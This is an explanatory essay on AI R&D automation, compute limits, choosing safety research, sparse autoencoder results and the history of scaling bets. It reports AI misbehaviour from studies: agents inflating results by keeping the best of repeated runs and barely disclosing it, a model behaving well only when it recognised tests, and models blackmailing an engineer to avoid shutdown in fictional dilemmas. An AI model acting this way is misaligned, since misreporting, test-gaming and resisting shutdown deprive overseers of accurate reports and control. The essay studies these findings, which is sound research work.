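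METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

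People working with agents also get faster as models improve. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two models, so it can't show how much either helps a person who would otherwise work alone. The task also suited agents well, because a program's running time is easy to measure.

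### Tests of open-ended invention

The AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected this pattern, as they thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas. METR's newer tests included some tasks that need judgement, and models did much worse on them. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

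Epoch AI tested invention more directly in an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way to train a model after pretraining. The researchers compared the results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method, invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

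On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains made outside the rules. Sol also seems to have achieved this result by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement.

Both models reported better results than their methods justified. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. The best of ten identical runs scores, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true mean, so even a useless change can look like an improvement. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them.

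Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better but still failed to match its result. So the difficulty was in carrying out an idea as well as in thinking of one.

The experiment covered only one invention, and Epoch AI chose one that had worked. Most human researchers given 3,000 GPU-hours would probably also fail to match a successful published method. The result is good evidence that these agents can't reliably produce such a method, but it doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher.

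In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) let agents choose their own approach to a broad question. They gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' two papers and clearly rejected both. A second model, running in different agent software, failed in the same ways.

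The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, and its essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains what went wrong. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly rejected them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Their own automated reviews had already listed many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats instead of trying another approach. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for using AI models unspent.

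Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon automate AI research, so they recruited collaborators with other views. Those collaborators disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their early conclusions.

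### How much compute limits progress

A production function shows how much agents can help if compute stays fixed. Economists often use a version with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. With equal weights on labour and compute,

output = (½ × labour^r + ½ × compute^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Labour includes work by both people and agents, and all three quantities start at 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of labour and compute. The table shows what happens when a laboratory adds labour without adding compute, and how much it would then gain by doubling its compute.

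| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Gain from doubling compute, at 10 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 83% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 41% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 21% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output can at most double, however many agents the laboratory runs, so the lead should spend her next dollar on chips. At an elasticity of 2, adding agents would keep raising output for much longer.

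Agents that choose better experiments help in a different way, by getting more from each GPU-hour. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half the compute, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). If that result held across the whole laboratory, it would be like having 2.3 times the chips. With an elasticity of 0.5 and ten times the labour, output would then rise from 1.8 to 3.7.

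The multiplier may not carry over to other research, because the tasks ran on one chip and gave quick, reliable scores. It has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the models' final results, ignoring compute, has doubled only about every 15 months. Agents are therefore improving faster at reaching a good result with little compute than at reaching a much better result.

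Estimates of the elasticity from AI lab data fall on both sides of 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and research compute, then looked at how the mix changed with prices. When they counted compute directly, the estimate was above 1. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the newest models, it was below 1, because those models were growing quickly and the number of possible experiments therefore grew much less than compute did.

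The answer therefore depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If small tests can identify good ideas, a laboratory can use more labour to design better tests, but if it can judge an idea only near full scale, extra labour soon becomes little use. The elasticity may differ between projects in the same laboratory, since only some improvements show up in small models.

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, say that the wider debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and they call for experiments. A large laboratory could run one by randomly giving some teams twice the compute and others twice the agent budget, then comparing how many improvements each group makes that hold up in an independent test.

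Kwa, a METR researcher, uses the amount of code Anthropic produces to try to estimate how much AI helps its researchers. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, they could then only double the amount of code they produce. A larger increase would mean either that coding can partly replace other work or that some of the extra code isn't worth much. The argument covers only two kinds of labour, so we can't use it to judge how well labour replaces compute. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

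METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence from inside a laboratory. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

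METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most here. Mowshowitz (2026) points out the redaction in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones). A doubling also doesn't rule out an elasticity of 0.5, because the formula allows output to approach twice its starting level.

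### Exploration or faster tuning

Agents strengthen the case for exploration only if the ideas they make cheaper to test are good enough. With the larger run as a fallback, the $2 million exploratory project that might pay $50 million was worth trying if its chance of success was above 4.8%. If agents halve its cost, the threshold falls to 2.4%. Some ideas the lead would have rejected then become worth testing, but one with a 2% chance of working still does not.

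So far, agents mostly adjust and combine known methods. In TasteVal's weaker runs, most submissions tuned an existing recipe, while in the stronger runs most combined published components. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either. Combining known methods may therefore be the best strategy with only 40 GPU-hours and a fixed problem.

Exploratory work also tends to lack a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks and gave the models only a general description of the goal. The multiplier fell by about half for both models, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5, though with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. Models are still worse than people at judging proposals when no result is available. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers'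 choices between AI safety proposals 60% of the time, while other researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time.

Even agents that only tune can help exploration, because they make fair comparisons less work for researchers. A person decides which idea to test, and the lead can have agents tune both the new method and the baseline at small sizes, where each run takes little compute.

Running more tests also produces more false successes. Suppose agents try 1,000 ideas, of which 10 work, and each pilot passes 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. About 58 ideas pass, and only 8 of them work. If the lead repeats those 58 pilots with new random seeds, about 9 pass again, of which 6 work. This adds only 6% more pilots, but agents may not run the repeats unless told to. In TasteVal, the strongest human experts first measured the random variation between runs, then ignored any improvement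 smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed.

The lead can find out where agents help by recording which tasks they finish without correction. She could start from Epoch AI's list of over sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. If her agents do well mainly at monitoring runs, tuning settings and speeding up code, most of the benefit will go to her larger run and to variants of known methods. In that case, she should move hours to exploration only for ideas that her own staff think are worth testing. A person should also review any agent's decision to drop a promising idea, because the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study abandoned their best directions after weak tests.

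## Choosing among safety research directions

The research lead has so far compared directions by how much they lower a loss, raise a pass rate or save compute. Many safety projects, which aim to keep AI systems from causing harm, don't produce such a number. Researchers have no agreed measure of how safe a model is, so they can't plot safety against compute and extend the curve. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls it "enormously challenging" to measure the success of alignment research, which tries to make models act as people intend, although counting common failures is easier.

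Success may also mean that something doesn't happen. Suppose a model sabotages its user's work once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks will find no sabotage about 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a tester needs to run about 30,000 tasks (3 divided by the rate). If a new training method cuts the rate tenfold, the tester needs about 300,000.

A measure can improve while the aim does not. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misbehaviour. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with being tested, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. A research lead who judged the safety training by the original score would have greatly overestimated its effect.

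### Sparse autoencoders and their scaling laws

Research on sparse autoencoders shows how a team can scale a proxy, a measure that stands in for the real aim, without getting much closer to that aim. Sparse autoencoders are a method in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number often seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers wanted to split the list into parts that were easier to interpret.

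Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this for GPT-4. Their method has four steps.

1. Record a layer's activations while the model reads a large amount of text.
2. Convert each list into a much longer list of numbers called latents, keep the k largest, and set the rest to zero.
3. Rebuild the original activations from those k latents.
4. Adjust both conversions to reduce the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations.

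Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one recognisable concept, because only a few are active at once. They check this by looking at the passages that activate each latent.

The largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens. Reconstruction error fell along a power law as compute grew, and a formula related the error to both k and the number of latents. With k at 32, the formula gives an error of 0.42 for 131,000 latents and 0.30 for 16 million, with a floor of about 0.20. On this scale, always guessing the average activation gives an error of 1. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that Anthropic's researchers also found predictable scaling that year.

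Gao and colleagues warned against treating lower error as the goal, because an autoencoder with unlimited latents could achieve perfect reconstruction by using a separate one for every possible activation, which would explain nothing. They therefore tested whether single latents could identify 61 known properties of text, such as its language. Larger autoencoders generally did better. Latents also beat single numbers from the model's activations, but that was a weak baseline because a simple classifier can combine all the activations at once.

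The choice of measure also affected how good the reconstruction looked. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their largest autoencoder's reconstructions, the autoencoder scored 98.2% on a common scale that compares the resulting damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. But GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that most papers reported such losses in a way that hid their size. Gao largely agreed in a reply, and proposed also judging autoencoders by how well people can explain their latents.

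### Tests on practical tasks

Scaling sparse autoencoders had been one of the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team tested the autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training). They predicted that a classifier using a few readable latents would do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations.

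The prediction was wrong. Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the 3,850 test prompts that differed from the training data. A classifier using one latent couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 latents, it did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on activations rebuilt by the autoencoders than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoders had lost useful information.

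*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several other uses, such as spotting poor-quality data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the team was repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once it found a strong baseline. The comparisons of optimisers with poorly tuned AdamW were misleading for the same reason.

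Smith and colleagues decided to give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Their own result alone would not have been enough to change course, but other groups had reported failures when using the method to steer models and to make them forget dangerous knowledge. They argued that if the method were a large advance, it should be easier to find tasks where it beat simple alternatives. They speculated that the field had invested too much in it, but they kept it as a tool and still saw value in studying its limitations.

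Their test favours linear probes in one respect. A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers can only use it to look for something they have already thought of. Autoencoders need no labels and can help researchers find things they had not thought to look for. In Smith and colleagues' own project, an autoencoder revealed that harmful and harmless prompts differed in their formatting, which a classifier could have exploited. Google DeepMind later credited autoencoders with helping researchers extract a model's hidden goal and discover that models plan ahead.

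### Where the method stands in 2026

Researchers who continued with sparse autoencoders have mostly used and refined them as one tool among several. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool" and introduces a version that averages over turns of a conversation. In May, Anthropic researchers reported a way to predict which features would change a model's behaviour. This bears on one of the practical weaknesses of sparse autoencoders.

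More recently, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* has challenged the reason for training a second network to untangle a model's neurons. It argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's group at the start-up Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the units it examined had one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. An OpenAI project in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. If the new estimate is right, researchers can study the neurons directly.

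Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) support this view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, but they also work at Goodfire, and Cammarata is a co-author. Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme, report a more independent test in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. A simple classifier also won this comparison, since classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than the neurons did.

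Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and others are more doubtful. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. According to the same summary, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks over 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still not understood. OpenAI has already discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

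### What to check before scaling a proxy

The scaling laws for sparse autoencoders helped predict reconstruction error, but a decision-maker also needed to know how useful a lower error would be. Google DeepMind's team says it spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and learned little in the first six months about whether they could make models readable. The team thinks it would have progressed much faster by measuring results on practical tasks.

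Before paying for a larger version of a method, a research lead should test at least three existing sizes on a task that matters independently of the method, and compare each with the best simple alternative. Suppose two successive tenfold increases in latents reduce the error rate on harmful requests from 12% to 11% and then to 10.5%, while a linear probe's error rate is 3%. If each further increase helps half as much as the last, the error rate will never fall below 10%. The lead should then stop scaling for this purpose, even if reconstruction error keeps falling smoothly.

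Google DeepMind also recommends trying the simplest methods first and limiting open-ended exploration, ideally to about two weeks. The researchers then look for a task that can test what they think they have found, and move on if there isn't one. But the task is still a proxy for their goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes that it should lie. This detector would pass a benchmark but miss strategic deception. A critic argues in *Balancing Rigor and Utility* that the team doesn't explain how researchers would notice when a task had stopped tracking their goal.

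### Training that carries over

Keeping a separate set of tests out of the research is a partial answer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why* while trying to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model working on its own could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, on average, across three such tests.

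| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with the model explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with such explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

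The last two rows look equally good on these tests but differed in the separate audits. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. The advice data was also much less like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies of a test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

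The improvement depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. With data on the same subject but without that step, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These experiments used older models, and the audits are also proxies, so neither can show that the training's effects would hold in every situation.

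Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. A safety method that works on one model may therefore need to be tested again on the next.

Methods developed to improve a benchmark score can still work beyond that benchmark. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop methods to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip.

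If agents can improve whatever has a good benchmark, a safety team should probably put more of its own time into building separate audits and working on problems without a benchmark. One such problem is how people can supervise a model whose work they can't judge. An agent's errors in researching that problem could also go unnoticed.

### Anthropic's interpretability team changes course

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards work that should produce results sooner. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim used to be a full account of how models work, built up from readable components. The team now puts more weight on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studies of how models think and how training generalises.

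Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants better ways to monitor activations directly. Monitoring activations is also needed to investigate actual misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions, because these investigations often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

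Lindsey's reasons concern present needs, whereas Google DeepMind's included disappointment with earlier results. Both teams could be right to change course, but if every laboratory prefers work that becomes useful within 18 months, somebody else will have to fund the research that takes longer. The update came less than two months after Cammarata argued that full understanding might be much easier than people had thought. An inexpensive independent test of that claim would be worth funding, because a positive result would change the value of work that both laboratories have given lower priority.

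### How safety funders choose

Philanthropic funders and public institutes often combine several methods of choosing projects. One is hits-based giving, a term associated with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), in which a funder accepts that most grants will achieve little because a few large successes could justify the rest. Suppose each grant has an independent 5% chance of a major result. A funder that makes 20 grants has a 36% chance of seeing no major result, and one that makes 60 has a 5% chance. A small funder can therefore choose well and still see no major result. In safety research it may also struggle to recognise a major result, since nobody can observe the disasters that a method prevented.

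In a call for proposals, a funder lists the problems it wants solved and invites researchers to apply. This helps fill gaps between agendas, which are broad programmes of work based on a shared idea of how to make AI safe. It also makes proposals easier to compare. But the results depend on the funder's view of which problems matter, so some funders reserve money for ideas outside the listed problems.

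Staged grants, which release money as the grantee meets milestones, limit losses just as staged investments in companies do. In safety research, however, the grantee may learn to meet the milestones without solving the problem. The funder can reduce this risk by having someone else run a separate audit and keeping its contents secret until the work is finished.

Some safety goals allow a clear milestone. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It expressed "moderate confidence" and set a target date of January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal in October. The bug bounty programme provided a baseline for measuring progress, which many safety projects lack.

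### Spreading or concentrating bets

The main argument for funding several agendas is that nobody knows how hard it will be to make AI safe. *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* describes a range of research meant to cover cases from easy to extremely difficult. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes that he considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. A method's success today may therefore be weak evidence that it will work in harder cases.

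Suppose a funder has ten grants to give. One agenda can succeed only if alignment turns out to be easy, and the other only if it turns out to be hard. Each grant to the right agenda has an independent 15% chance of solving the problem. If the two cases are equally likely, putting all ten grants into one agenda gives a 40% chance of success, and putting five into each gives 56%. But if the funder is 80% sure that alignment is easy, the best split is nine grants to the first agenda and one to the second, which is hardly better than giving all ten to the first.

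Concentration makes more sense when an agenda needs a minimum amount of work before it produces anything. If that minimum were six grants, giving five to each agenda would achieve nothing. Many small teams could not have supplied the large amounts of compute that sparse autoencoders for frontier models needed, along with the special methods to keep most of their latents from going unused. Teams that work on the same agenda can also share tools and check one another's results.

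Google DeepMind's team also favours research that will produce results soon, because it thinks very capable AI might arrive within two to five years. It is sceptical of long projects without intermediate tests, and would usually wait to study problems that don't appear in today's models. Someone who doubts there will be time to study those problems later has a reason to start now, even without a good proxy.

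A team of ten can commit to one agenda while funders keep the field varied by making sure that other teams pursue different ones. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse-engineering models. With that many already working on it, one more researcher will probably add less than they would on a neglected problem, unless recent results have made reverse engineering look much more promising.

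### The safety value of predictability

Evaluators can prepare for predictable scaling, a safety advantage that ordinary comparisons of returns leave out. If a laboratory plans a run with ten times the compute, evaluators have months to build harder tests and strengthen safeguards, although they can't predict from a loss forecast exactly which abilities will appear. An exploratory success can arrive without that warning. Training compute has recently grown 4.3-fold a year, so a new method with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 would deliver roughly 19 months of growth at once. A research lead who finds such a gain should fund new safety tests before scaling it up, but this risk isn't a reason to avoid exploration, which may also produce better safety methods.

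## How bets on scaling have turned out

The best-known argument for betting on scaling is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). It reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation were the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

His four main cases follow the same pattern. In chess, most researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go 20 years later, once programs combined search with self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Early vision programs looked for edges and other features that people had chosen, but neural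 networks that learn their own features later did much better.

Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount, so building in human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a system, and at first it does help. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and the built-in knowledge can make the extra computation harder to use. The system's progress levels off, and a method that scales with computation overtakes it.

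Somebody still had to invent the winning methods. Sutton himself names hidden Markov models (the statistical method used for speech), self-play, and convolution, in which a network looks for the same pattern everywhere in an image. A laboratory with a thousand times more computing power but only hand-written edge detectors would not have produced modern computer vision. Convolution also builds in a human assumption, that a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears. The essay is therefore a better argument for preferring exploratory ideas that keep improving with more compute than for putting every GPU-hour into the current method.

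Sutton also chose his cases in hindsight and didn't count the methods that used a lot of computation and still failed. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems the lesson holds for, and what researchers should do where current methods run into diminishing returns. Past cases can't settle whether the lesson will hold for a laboratory's next training run. A forecast made before the run is a better test because the result can prove it wrong.

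### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI made an early bet on scaling in 2020 with GPT-3, which kept most of GPT-2's design but had 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. Kaplan and colleagues had published their scaling law a few months earlier, and OpenAI reported in the GPT-3 paper that loss kept following that law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations.

No such curve existed for what GPT-3 would be able to do. A version with 13 billion parameters added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly about half the time, while the full model was nearly always right. Yet on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the full model did no better than guessing. The bet succeeded even though GPT-3 was trained on too little data for its size.

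OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes forecasts of the model's final loss and of a task score. OpenAI forecast the loss on its own code using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made this forecast shortly after the run began, without looking at partial results, and the forecast was very accurate. The ratio of 10,000 is far above the 300 in Marin's test, but OpenAI did not publish the compute, the data or the fitted constants, so outsiders can't check how hard the forecast was.

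For its second forecast, OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It published the result for one group, where the forecast was very close. It reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. Leaving out the hardest problems made forecasting easier, since small models probably scored near zero on them.

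OpenAI also described a task, called hindsight neglect, on which extrapolation would have failed. The model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

### GPT-4.5 and the smaller GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after a very large pretraining run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found the model disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

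The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, helps explain the reaction. The table gives Epoch AI's scores, which can differ by a point or two from those published at other times because Epoch AI updates the index. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Release | Reasoning model | Index score |
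|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, last version listed | November 2024 | No | 129.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | Yes | 141.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | No | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150.0 |

GPT-4.5 was the best model without reasoning training. It scored about 2 points above the trend for such models, or roughly four months ahead, and had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o. OpenAI published no forecast for it, so outsiders can't tell whether it fell short of its scaling law. It disappointed people mainly because a different method had become a much cheaper way to get better results.

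OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each numbered generation of GPT, but it broke this pattern with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI had a better use for its compute in post-training, the stages after pretraining, which include reinforcement learning. Until late 2024, most laboratories had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining, though Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate that varies with the benchmark. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, which could match one that had cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train.

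OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time and too many experiments, because larger models take longer on each training task and good post-training data takes time to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since 2023. Although the final training run was smaller, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's R&D compute spending nearly doubled in 2025, to about $9 billion, a figure that relies on projections.

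In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training had been cheap to expand only because it started so small, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that it was growing tenfold every four months. In the illustration above, one tenfold increase would bring post-training to $20 million, equal to pretraining, and then tripling it would double the cost of the whole run. Epoch AI warned that its prediction could be wrong if data or training tasks ran short.

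The prediction appears to have been right. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the Chinese news report *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026) calls it the company's largest training project so far. OpenAI's research vice-president said pretraining used more than 100,000 GPUs. Artificial Analysis notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, but Our World in Data estimates that training took 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is close to the 10²⁷ FLOP that Transformer says GPT-5 would have needed to continue the old pattern. OpenAI therefore seems to have returned to that pattern about a year late, with a better method to scale.

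### What experts expected

In a survey of researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025, 76% of respondents considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fortune (2025) contrasted this result with the forecasts of company leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had said that AGI could come as early as 2026.

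According to a post by van der Weij, the survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies. Fewer may have answered this question, because AAAI (2025) let respondents choose their topics. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, such as robots, and a similar share for general intelligence would be about 147 people.

Nobody can score the survey cleanly, because its question set no date and people disagree about whether general intelligence has arrived. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI says Astra likely marks the onset of general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. Even if Astra counts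 as general intelligence, the respondents could still be right about scaling current approaches, because OpenAI also changed its methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets" across pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

Forecasts with numbers and dates are easier to judge. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard maths problems with checkable answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. The 80% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes four times out of five.

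| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks that someone who expected advances the leaders predicted within six months to take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

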